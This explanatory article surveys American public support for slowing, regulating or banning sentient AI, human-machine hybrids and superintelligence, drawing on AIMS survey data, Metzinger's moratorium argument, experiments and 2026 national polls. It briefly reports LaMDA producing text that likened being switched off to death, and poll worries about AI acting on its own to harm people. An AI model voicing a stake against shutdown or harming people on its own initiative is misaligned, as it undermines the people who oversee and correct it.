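# Public Support for Slowing, Regulating and Banning Human-Like and Sentient AI

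## The proposals and how a survey measures support for them

Since the early 2020s, researchers and pollsters have asked American adults whether governments should slow AI development, regulate AI, or ban some kinds of it. Much of this polling concerns AI in general, but a smaller part concerns machines that could feel and people joined to machines. The main source on that part is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a US research group, has run since 2021. Majorities in the survey have backed several bans.

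Lawmakers might respond to these opinions by limiting the computing power that AI developers may use, and consumers might refuse to buy or use technologies they dislike.

### What sentience means

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) defined sentience for AIMS respondents as the ability to have "positive and negative experiences", such as happiness and suffering. There is no agreement on whether any AI is sentient or ever could be.

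Sentience is narrower than consciousness, which means having any subjective experience. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's example of a "Vulcan" whose experiences never feel good or bad. The Vulcan is conscious but not sentient. Many writers still use the two words interchangeably.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) points out in *Artificial Suffering* that intelligence and feeling are not conceptually linked, so a fairly unintelligent machine might suffer intensely and a highly intelligent one might feel nothing. A ban on sentient AI would therefore cover different systems from a ban on very capable AI, at least in principle.

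A chatbot trained on human writing can appear to have feelings, because it can produce sentences about fear and loneliness whether or not it feels anything. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) sort possible futures by whether advanced AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. Society could make the mistake of ignoring machines that suffer, or of caring for machines that feel nothing at the expense of people and animals. Fernandez and colleagues think the first mistake is worse. A poll provides evidence only about what society believes, not about whether AI is conscious.

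Experts disagree about whether AI can be conscious. Computational functionalists hold that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever hardware runs them, while biological naturalists hold that only living things can have it. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) saw little reason to believe that any existing system was conscious, but took seriously the prospect that someone could build a conscious system soon.

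### What the proposals would limit

Besides sentient AI, pollsters ask about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in all areas (some questionnaires say "smarter-than-human AI"). They also ask about AI-enhanced humans, whose abilities are increased by AI joined to their body or brain, and robot-human hybrids, which are part human and part machine. Mind uploading would mean copying a human mind into a computer, where it would run as software. "Human-like AI" is a looser label for AI that has, or appears to have, human traits such as feelings, a personality or a body.

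Respondents often have to guess what the terms in a proposal mean. Anthis and colleagues defined sentience on every page that used the word, but did not define an AI-enhanced human or a robot-human hybrid. They wanted to spare respondents effort and keep quirks of wording from influencing the answers. As a result, one person may picture a cyborg from a film and another a patient with a brain implant, and both answers are counted in the same percentage.

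The proposed limits differ in strength. A slowdown is any measure meant to slow development without forbidding it. Regulation sets conditions on what developers may do, and may or may not slow them down. A ban forbids developing the technology. These categories can overlap. For example, one AIMS item concerned "government regulation that slows down AI development", which is both a slowdown and regulation. A temporary ban, called a pause or moratorium, halts some development for a stated time or until a condition is met.

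### Metzinger's case for a moratorium

The best-known argument for banning sentient AI for its own sake is Metzinger's. He wants a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer, and there might one day be far more of them than there are humans. Metzinger calls this an "explosion of negative phenomenology", where negative phenomenology is any experience that a system would avoid if it had the choice. Such an explosion could be irrevocable.
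3. Science has no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that carries over from nervous systems to other hardware. So nobody can currently calculate the risk.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size.
5. Therefore the research that runs it should stop, at least until understanding is much deeper.

The ban's 2050 end date is provisional. Metzinger also proposes a duty to fund research on suffering, and the results might justify lifting the ban early or extending it.

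Metzinger begins that research by proposing four conditions that are necessary for suffering, though he does not claim that they are sufficient together. The system must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a pain as its own. It must have states with negative valence, such as the frustration of something it wants. Those states must also be "transparent", in the technical sense that the system cannot experience them as representations and so cannot distance itself from them. If engineers can reliably block any one of these conditions, the machine will not suffer.

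Metzinger assumes near the start that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, and much of his argument depends on this. For someone who weighs the two equally, the first step is somewhat weaker if the machines might also have good lives. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes the related point that a conscious AI that could not suffer might still be able to flourish, and might deserve moral consideration for that reason.

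In the main reply, Butlin and Lappas accept the danger but reject the proposed remedy. They argue that research on AI consciousness can help careless developers build systems that suffer, but can also show which ingredients consciousness requires, so that companies can leave them out and test whether they succeeded. They also think conscious systems may arrive by accident. Their example is the Perceiver, a 2021 neural network whose designers unintentionally included some elements of a "global workspace", the shared hub for information that one leading theory treats as the basis of consciousness. Abstaining from consciousness research would not prevent such accidents. They would permit work on conscious systems only if it contributes significantly to understanding such systems and preventing their mistreatment, and only with effective safeguards against suffering.

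The two positions partly overlap, since Metzinger also wants research into suffering and concedes that this research might lead to the first suffering machine. The point about accidents is a stronger objection to his proposal. His ban covers research that *knowingly* risks consciousness, and a company that trains ever larger models while sincerely regarding them as tools would seem to fall outside it.

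McClelland worries instead that a rule against building AI that might be conscious needs a line between systems that certainly are not conscious and systems that might be, and experts cannot agree on which side today's language models fall. He would rather ban AI with valenced states, meaning states that would feel good or bad *if* the system were conscious. Ordinary research might detect those states without first solving the problem of consciousness. He notes that sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so one can rule out colour experience in sharks without settling whether they are conscious. If advanced AI needs valenced states, the ban would mean giving up the benefits of advanced AI, but McClelland leaves it to critics to show that it does need them.

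### Protecting the machine and protecting people

Only a minority of people who want AI restrained are motivated by concern for the AI itself. More often they want to protect people, for instance from losing their jobs or losing control of the technology. Fernandez and colleagues noted that Pause AI, a campaign group, put AI suffering last on its list of risks, and that a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and others left it out.

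A respondent who agrees with a ban on sentient AI may pity the machine or fear it, and the answer alone does not show which. The difference would start to matter if a sentient system already existed, because respondents who pitied it would want it protected, while those who feared it might want it switched off.

### How the subject reached the public

In February 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, tweeted that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". The debate over AI consciousness reached a much wider audience that June because of LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing it for discriminatory language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), in *The Washington Post*, reported that LaMDA generated text about its rights and personhood. When Lemoine asked about its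 fears, it generated a reply that likened being turned off to death. Lemoine concluded that it was a person. Google's reviewers disagreed, and the company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality. In July it dismissed him and called his claims "wholly unfounded" (*Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient*, Cyprus Mail, 2022).

Tiku also tried LaMDA and asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and the answer was no. Lemoine's explanation was that LaMDA had responded like a robot because Tiku had treated it like one. This undercuts his own evidence, because a system that adapts to its user in this way would also give person-like answers to someone hoping to find a person.

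Kahn (2022) found in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that AI researchers almost unanimously rejected the claim. Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, thought the episode showed how prone some people are to confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness. Pollsters who ask the public about sentient AI have to account for the same confusion, even if they begin with a definition.

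OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people had soon talked to a chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders could audit. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the request did not extend to all AI research, or to products already on the market.

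The letter warned of harm to people from propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might one day outnumber and replace humans, but did not mention whether those minds might suffer. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. Lifting the prohibition would therefore depend partly on public opinion.

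The first AIMS wave ran in November and December 2021, before all of this. The next two ran between April and July 2023, just after the letter.

### How to read a poll

Each of those waves had between about 1,100 and 1,230 respondents. Whether so few people can represent a whole country depends first on how the pollster finds them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) distinguishes two methods. For a probability sample, the pollster picks at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. For a nonprobability sample, the pollster uses people who have come forward in other ways, often by opting in to an online panel. Anthis and colleagues recruited AIMS respondents through commercial panels, including those of Ipsos and Dynata. The sample is "nationally representative" in the sense that they balanced it against census figures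 for age, gender, race, income and education.

Weighting corrects the small mismatches that remain. In the main 2023 wave, women made up 54% of the sample but 51% of the adult population, so each woman's answer counts as 51/54, or about 0.94, of a response and each man's as 49/46, or about 1.07. Adjusting next for age slightly disturbs the gender balance, so the statistician repeats the adjustments until all the traits match, a procedure called raking. Raking corrects only the traits it adjusts for, so if people who join online panels are keener on technology than others of the same age, sex and schooling, that difference remains.

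The margin of error describes how far a result might stray through the luck of the draw. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when opinion divides evenly, so pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5. With 1,100 people:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,100) ≈ 1.96 × 0.0151 ≈ 0.03

The margin of error is 3 percentage points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 3 points of the true one. The margin is larger for smaller groups, reaching nearly 6 points for a group of 300 respondents, such as those under 35. It is also larger when comparing two figures, because both have sampling error. A percentage has to change by more than about 4 points between the main AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

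All this assumes random selection. For an opt-in sample, the margin has to rest on modelling assumptions instead, according to Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* The 3-point margin that Anthis and colleagues give for AIMS is therefore better read as a minimum. Real errors can be much larger. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, rather than the 5% expected from chance alone. Election pollsters face problems that AIMS does not, such as predicting who will vote, but they can check their estimates against the result. Only a referendum would allow the same check on support for banning sentient AI.

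Finally, the form of the question affects measured support. Many AIMS items are statements that respondents rate on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "no opinion" option at the end. A headline figure for agreement combines the three levels of agreement, so "somewhat agree" counts as much as "strongly agree". Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which is known as acquiescence bias. The figure also depends on whether "no opinion" answers are included in the total. If 550 of 1,100 people agree, 350 disagree and 200 have no opinion, support is 50% of everyone asked, or 61% of those who took a side.

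## Surveys on sentient AI and human-machine combinations

Three AIMS surveys supply most of the evidence on how Americans see sentient AI. The researchers surveyed 1,232 US adults in late 2021 and repeated the main survey with 1,169 people in 2023. They also ran a one-off supplement with 1,099 people between May and July 2023. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, mentions further waves in 2024 and 2025.

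### What the researchers asked

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reproduces the questions from 2021. Respondents read a definition of "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities that humans build, now or in the future, with or without a physical body. Its examples were robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains, so a careful reader would have thought of much more than chatbots. The supplement also defined large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as algorithms that can recognize, summarize and generate text after training on massive datasets.

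Respondents rated how far they agreed with similarly worded statements supporting worldwide bans on developing sentient robots/AIs, AI-enhanced humans, and robot-human hybrids. Metzinger's proposed moratorium partly inspired these items, but they include no end date or reason for the ban. In the main survey, they appeared among statements about protecting sentient AI, for instance from having to work without its consent.

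In the supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked about danger and safety before asking how people should treat AI. They also dropped the word "sentient" from most of the statements about treatment, which matters for some of the comparisons below.

Weighting made the 2021 survey less precise than its sample size suggests, because when some answers count more than others, the results depend more on who happens to take part. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, was 942. This raises the margin of error on an evenly divided question from 2.8 to 3.2 percentage points. Weighting barely reduced the precision of the supplement, which had an effective sample size of 1,082.

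### Support for each ban

Among people who gave an opinion, a majority backed every ban in every survey:

| Proposed ban | 2021 | Main survey, 2023 | Supplement, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 57.7% | 61.5% | 69.5% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63.4% | 65.8% | 71.1% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 64.6% | 67.8% | 72.3% |
| Superintelligence | – | – | 62.9% |
| Data centers large enough to train superintelligence | – | – | 64.4% |

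The last two items appeared only in the supplement. Its figures are higher than those of the main 2023 survey on all three items that appeared in both.

Hybrids always rank first among the three shared items, followed by AI-enhanced humans and then sentient AI. Superintelligence comes last in the supplement, more than nine points behind hybrids, which is a little surprising because it is the technology that campaigners against AI risk fear most. Respondents may not have been ranking the technologies by danger, or they may have thought that "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", the questionnaire's wording, sounded more useful than a hybrid. In the supplement, 59% opposed mind uploading, another way of combining people with machines, although someone can oppose a practice without wanting a law against it.

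All the percentages in the table leave out people who chose "no opinion". On the sentient AI item in 2021 these were 16.9% of respondents, according to Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The share of everyone asked who backed that ban was therefore:

57.7% × (1 − 0.169) ≈ 48%

About 35% opposed the ban, so it had clearly more supporters than opponents in 2021, but not a majority of the whole sample. The bans on AI-enhanced humans and on hybrids each had majority support, at roughly 55%. These two figures are estimates based on the average share of "no opinion" answers that Pauketat and colleagues give for the three items.

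### The forecasters' error

Even 48% was about twice what forecasters had expected. In early March 2022, after the survey but before its results came out, 35 people on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, predicted support for the ban on sentient AI. Their median forecast was 24.4%, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 13% to 38%.

They also underestimated agreement with several other items. They expected 14.8% to support legal rights for sentient AI, but 37.2% did. They expected 3.7% to call the welfare of AI one of the most important social issues in the world, but 30.3% did. They came close on whether AI may harm future generations, expecting 65.7% to agree when 69.2% did.

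The simplest explanation is that online forecasters are a poor guide to public opinion. Acquiescence bias may also have led respondents to agree with statements that few of them would have come up with themselves. The item on AI welfare makes this fairly plausible, because it is hard to believe that three in ten Americans really considered robot welfare one of the world's most pressing issues a year before ChatGPT's release.

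The survey's designers did better than that, but they also tended to guess low. Before the survey, they predicted a range for each of 77 results, with 80% confidence that the true figure would fall inside it. If they had judged their uncertainty correctly, about 62 results would have fallen inside their ranges. Pauketat counts 53, with 18 above the range and six below.

### What respondents may have pictured

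It is unclear what respondents thought "AI-enhanced humans" meant. Taken literally, the phrase covers a deaf person whose hearing aid uses AI to pick out speech, an amputee with an AI-controlled hand, and perhaps anyone who relies on a phone to remember things. It seems unlikely that the 71% of Americans who supported a ban all wanted it to cover hearing aids.

The survey's researchers presume that people were thinking of something more futuristic, like *RoboCop*. That is reasonable, but they did not ask. They advise more research before anyone bases policy on these answers. It is similarly unclear what respondents took "robot-human hybrid" to mean.

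Respondents received a definition of sentience, but many doubted that any AI could meet it. Asked in 2021 whether AI could ever be sentient, 35% said yes, 24% said no, and 42% were not sure. In the same survey, 18% thought sentient AI already existed. The ban would therefore cover something that some respondents thought impossible and others thought already existed.

### Concern for sentient AI

People can want to prevent sentient AI without being hostile to it. In the main 2023 survey, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect and 38% supported granting it legal rights. Pauketat and colleagues report that most respondents in 2021 condemned cruelty to sentient AI. For example, 82% wanted to protect it from people who enjoy inflicting pain on it, and 68% thought it wrong to physically damage it without its consent.

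Fewer respondents agreed with statements that implied AI should have closer to equal standing with humans. Only 48% would include sentient AI in the "moral circle", a term the survey did not define but which normally means the beings whose interests count. Most (80%) agreed that robots and AI should be subservient to humans.

In 2021, about 48% of all respondents backed the ban on sentient AI. About 62% agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, assuming that a typical share of respondents (17%) had no opinion on that statement. These shares add up to 110%, so at least 10% of respondents both backed the ban and agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. The overlap is probably much larger. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 30%.

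Supporting a ban on creating sentient AI is consistent with believing that any sentient AI that exists should be treated with respect. Someone can oppose breeding dogs that struggle to breathe and still insist that those already born get good veterinary care. Here the opposition to breeding comes from concern for the dogs, and Metzinger's argument against creating sentient machines similarly rests on concern for the machines. But a person could also hold both views for separate reasons, supporting the ban out of fear and condemning cruelty out of general decency.

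The 2021 results do not show whether pity or fear is the more common reason for supporting the bans. Pauketat and colleagues averaged the three ban items into an index of caution, which was not correlated with their measures of moral consideration for sentient AI. Support for the bans therefore did not predict whether someone would, for example, think it wrong to torture a sentient machine. Pity may have moved some supporters and fear others, with the two groups cancelling out in the overall figure, or caution and moral consideration may simply have been unrelated.

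In the 2023 supplement, respondents who saw AI as dangerous, and who wanted the bans, tended to care less about how people treat AI. They also trusted AI less and attributed less of a mind to language models. In their report on the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues call this a potential trade-off between caution and moral consideration. If the trade-off is real and caution reduces concern, campaigns that stress the dangers of AI could leave the public less willing to protect a sentient AI that someone builds anyway.

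The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than the report on the supplement suggests. The report says every wave had shown the pattern, but in 2021 caution was associated only with predictions that the welfare of sentient AI would matter less as a social issue and would need fewer advocates. The supplement's statements about treatment also concerned robots and AI in general, because the researchers had dropped the word "sentient". Someone might well think that people owe a great deal to machines that can suffer but nothing to other machines.

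Concern was high again when the supplement mentioned suffering. 68% agreed that if a large language model developed the capacity to suffer, people would have to make sure they did not cause it unnecessary suffering. Almost the same share of the sample (69.5%) wanted to ban sentient AI.

### What predicts support

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used the supplement to find out how supporters of restrictions differ from opponents. They first combined six items into two scales from 1 to 7.

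Their slowdown scale averages support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation. They reversed the answers to the last item so that a high score always means support for slowing down. Their ban scale averages support for banning superintelligence, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI. It leaves out AI-enhanced humans and hybrids, so it doesn't directly measure support for banning those.

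The average scores were 4.79 for slowdown and 4.71 for bans. The AIMS researchers usually count "no opinion" as 4 and "somewhat agree" as 5. If they did so here, the average respondent leaned towards restriction, but not strongly.

Next, Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent personally, people in the US, and future generations. They built three further scales for trust in government, in AI companies and in AI technologies such as chatbots. Then they estimated how well each of these predicts the two outcomes when the others stay the same, along with age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. The full model, with 1,098 respondents, gives these standardized coefficients:

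| Predictor | Slowdown | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |

A standardized coefficient measures both variables in standard deviations, so that scales with different spreads can be compared. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The 0.59 means that if two people are alike on everything else in the model, but one scores one standard deviation higher on perceived risk, the model predicts that person will score 0.59 standard deviations higher on the ban scale.

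On the original scales, one standard deviation is 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.63 points for support for bans. A person who scores 1.62 points higher on perceived risk should therefore score about 0.59 × 1.63 ≈ 0.96 points higher on support for bans. A person who scores one standard deviation higher on trust in AI technologies should score only about a quarter of a point lower on support for bans.

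Perceived risk also improved the predictions considerably. Demographic traits and exposure to AI explained 6% of the variation in support for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 20%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. For the slowdown scale, the figures were 8%, 28% and 46%. Women and older people were slightly more supportive of both bans and a slowdown, and education made no difference. Conservatives were somewhat more supportive of bans, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the model included perceived risk.

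Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust the government more are more likely to want regulation, but this positive link appears only when comparing people with the same level of trust in AI companies and in AI itself. When trust in governments was measured with a single direct question, the link was small (0.08 for both outcomes), and the simple correlation with support for bans was negative (−0.20). People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies and AI, and people with that trust want fewer restrictions.

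Their main measure of government trust gives larger coefficients, but two of its three questions ask whether governments have the *power* to regulate AI. The finding may therefore partly reflect that people favor regulation more when they think it would work.

### Why perceived risk may not be the cause

One survey at one point in time cannot establish that fear of AI makes people want to ban it, although that may well be true. Someone who dislikes AI for another reason, perhaps because it threatens their trade or offends their religion, might want a ban first and come to see AI as dangerous later. Alarming news could also produce both attitudes at once. It is also unclear how separate the two attitudes are, since people who agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that governments should ban superintelligence could be expressing a single opinion in two ways.

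The question format probably also makes the link between perceived risk and support for bans look stronger than it is. Agreeing with any item on either scale raises the score, so acquiescence bias inflates both. The slowdown scale is partly protected by its reversed item, which may partly explain why perceived risk predicts support for a slowdown a little less well than support for bans.

Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for causes with these data, and they call for experiments. They also ran a standard check of whether measuring everything in one survey had distorted the results. A single underlying factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the answers, below the 50% that researchers usually treat as a warning sign. Bullock and colleagues describe such checks as suggestive, though, rather than conclusive.

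### Conjectures about motive

Perceived risk is only part of the explanation. It is easy to see how superintelligence might endanger a respondent's grandchildren, but much harder to see how an AI-enhanced human would. Researchers at the Sentience Institute have suggested other motives, but these are conjectures that cannot be tested with the AIMS data.

One possible explanation is that people see sentient AI as a threat to human distinctiveness. They may regard sentience as belonging to humans, or at least to living things, and resent the prospect of machines having it. This would fit the ranking of the bans quite well, because a robot-human hybrid blurs the line between people and machines and a data center does not.

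Another possible explanation is prejudice against minds that do not run on biological material, which the researchers call substratism, by analogy with racism and speciesism. In 2021 they measured it with statements such as "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and respondents who scored lower on substratism showed more moral consideration for AI. Substratism could explain opposition to sentient machines. It seems less able to explain opposition to AI-enhanced humans, who would still be mostly biological, unless people feel that machine parts contaminate a body, a possibility the researchers also mention.

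They also suggest status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are whether or not a change would be an improvement. This might account for majorities against five technologies, but it does not explain why hybrids are less popular than superintelligence. Finally, people may have a general sense that advanced AI is risky and apply it to anything with "AI" or "robot" in its name, in which case the differences between the items would mean little.

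### Experiments on sentience and autonomy

If the idea about human distinctiveness is right, a machine that makes its own decisions should probably threaten people more than a machine that can feel. Most people accept that animals feel pain, but they are more inclined to see making one's own decisions as a human privilege. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) discuss this idea in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* when interpreting four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total. They wanted to separate the effects of sentience from those of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself, because stories about AI usually combine the two.

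Ordinary people also combine autonomy and sentience. In pilot studies, the researchers asked 374 participants what each word meant and which capacities belonged to it. Participants associated autonomy with independence, free will and making one's own choices. They associated sentience mainly with feelings, but also with self-awareness, human-like intelligence and free will. A respondent who agrees to ban "sentience in robots/AIs" may therefore be thinking partly of a machine with free will, even when a definition on the same page refers to happiness and suffering.

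In the experiments, participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that performs calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and decided to stop doing mathematics and read about wind instead. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time afterwards. In matching descriptions, Corion had no independence or no feelings. Participants were randomly assigned to the descriptions, so differences between the groups should be due to what they read, apart from random variation.

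Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI. The ban measure averaged three items, including those on banning sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Effect on perceived harm from AI | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Autonomy raised it | None detected |
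| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Sentience raised it | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Autonomy raised it | Sentience lowered it |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both, without the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels | Autonomy raised it slightly | None detected |

In Experiment 2, participants who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100, compared with 6 among those who read that it was not. Reading about the sentient Corion raised support for bans there by about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.30 standard deviations, but in Experiment 3 it lowered support by roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

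Pauketat and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. The first is that ChatGPT had come out in the meantime and changed the news about AI. The second is that the explicit labels may have confused people by separating two ideas they normally hold together. Experiment 4 tested the second explanation by removing the labels, and the effect of sentience disappeared.

Experiment 4 deserves the most weight because it was almost six times the size of Experiment 2. Its margin of error for an effect is about 0.1 standard deviations either way, so an effect of 0.30, like the one in Experiment 2, would almost certainly have shown up. Reading about one sentient assistant probably has little or no effect on whether people want bans, and the earlier results, which went in opposite directions, were probably at least partly due to chance.

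The same descriptions did change how participants thought people should treat AI. In Experiments 3 and 4, those who read about a sentient Corion agreed more strongly, for example, that AI deserves respect. Reading about a sentient AI therefore increased moral concern but did not consistently raise or lower support for bans. This is weak evidence against the trade-off between moral concern and support for bans, and against the idea that most supporters of bans want to spare machines from suffering.

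However, it is weak evidence on suffering because the breeze gave Corion pleasure. In Experiment 2, participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which is unfair but far from the mass suffering that Metzinger fears. A description of a machine in agony might have affected support for bans differently.

The participants were also not typical Americans, as they came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that 57% of Prolific participants supported a ban on sentient AI in 2024, compared with 66% of the more representative AIMS sample.

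Autonomy fits the prediction about human distinctiveness better than sentience does. It made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, whereas sentience did so only in Experiment 2. Autonomy never detectably raised support for bans, although an earlier study that Pauketat and colleagues cite found that describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research.

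At first sight this is bad news for the theory that perceived risk causes support for bans, since the experiments raised the one and not the other. But the increases in perceived harm were too small for a fair test. Suppose that perceived harm does drive support for bans, as strongly as the correlation between them in Experiment 1 (0.51) would suggest. Autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations in that experiment, so it should have raised support for bans by about:

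0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

The measured increase of 0.12 is very close to the prediction, but with 254 participants it can't be distinguished from zero. In Experiment 4, autonomy barely changed perceived harm, so the same reasoning predicts an increase of about 0.06, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,451 participants. To test the theory properly, researchers would need to change people's sense of danger much more than a page about Corion did.

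## National polls on the pace of AI and on superintelligence

Most pollsters ask about AI in general, and the question they repeat most often is whether it is developing too fast. In a September 2026 poll, 64% of US adults thought so, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between September 24 and 28. The margin of error was 2.9 points, which presumably allows for weighting, since the formula for a simple random sample of that size gives only 2.1.

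Three other polls in 2026 gave nearly the same result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey. YouGov (2026) asked the question for *The Economist* between May 29 and June 1. Fox News's *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a January poll of registered voters about the *use* of AI rather than its development.

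| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |

The Pew and AP-NORC results are slightly less alike than they look, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a pace. Among people who picked one, 75% (63/84) said "too quickly" in Pew's survey, compared with about 65% in AP-NORC's. Perhaps unsure people choose "about right" when they aren't offered a "not sure" option. Either way, very few Americans want AI to go faster.

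### Slowing AI without stopping it

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, although there was optimism about scientific advances.

The pace question also doesn't specify who should slow AI down, but other polls suggest that most people want the government involved. In March 2026, 74% of adults told Quinnipiac University (2026) that government regulation of AI use did not go far enough. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March and found that 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,500 adults in March, more wanted government policy to restrict AI use than to promote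 it.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Most of the same people also thought it highly important to grow the economy, and about half wanted to promote technological innovation. Respondents could call several goals important without choosing between them, so the poll does not show which of these they would sacrifice for control.

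In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to racing China. Because the question involved a trade-off, this is better evidence that people would accept some downsides, although being careful is easy to favor.

Despite public support for regulation, 63% of voters in Fox's January poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. Not everyone who thinks AI is moving too fast blames the government for its pace. When CBS News (2025) asked in December about the Trump administration's focus on "promoting AI development", 45% answered "too much", 43% "right amount" and 12% "not enough".

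### Prohibiting or pausing superintelligence

Fewer pollsters have asked about superintelligence, and most of those who have work for organizations with a position on it. The most detailed US poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the results. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points assumes a simple random sample and doesn't account for weighting, so the results are less precise than they look beside AP-NORC's.

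Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The examples included inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. Respondents also read about the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. They were told that, according to many AI researchers, superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which could well have made them more cautious.

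After that introduction, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or be developed only once it was confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Of all respondents, 30% chose "never", and about 34% would allow it on that condition. Only 16% favored developing it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The institute's 2025 statement also calls for a conditional prohibition, so people in both groups could sign it. The 64% is therefore a better guide to support for the statement than the 30%. In 2023, the AIMS supplement found that 63% of respondents with an opinion supported an outright ban on superintelligence. Many people who say they support an outright ban may want a conditional one, but the two surveys differ in too many other ways to be sure.

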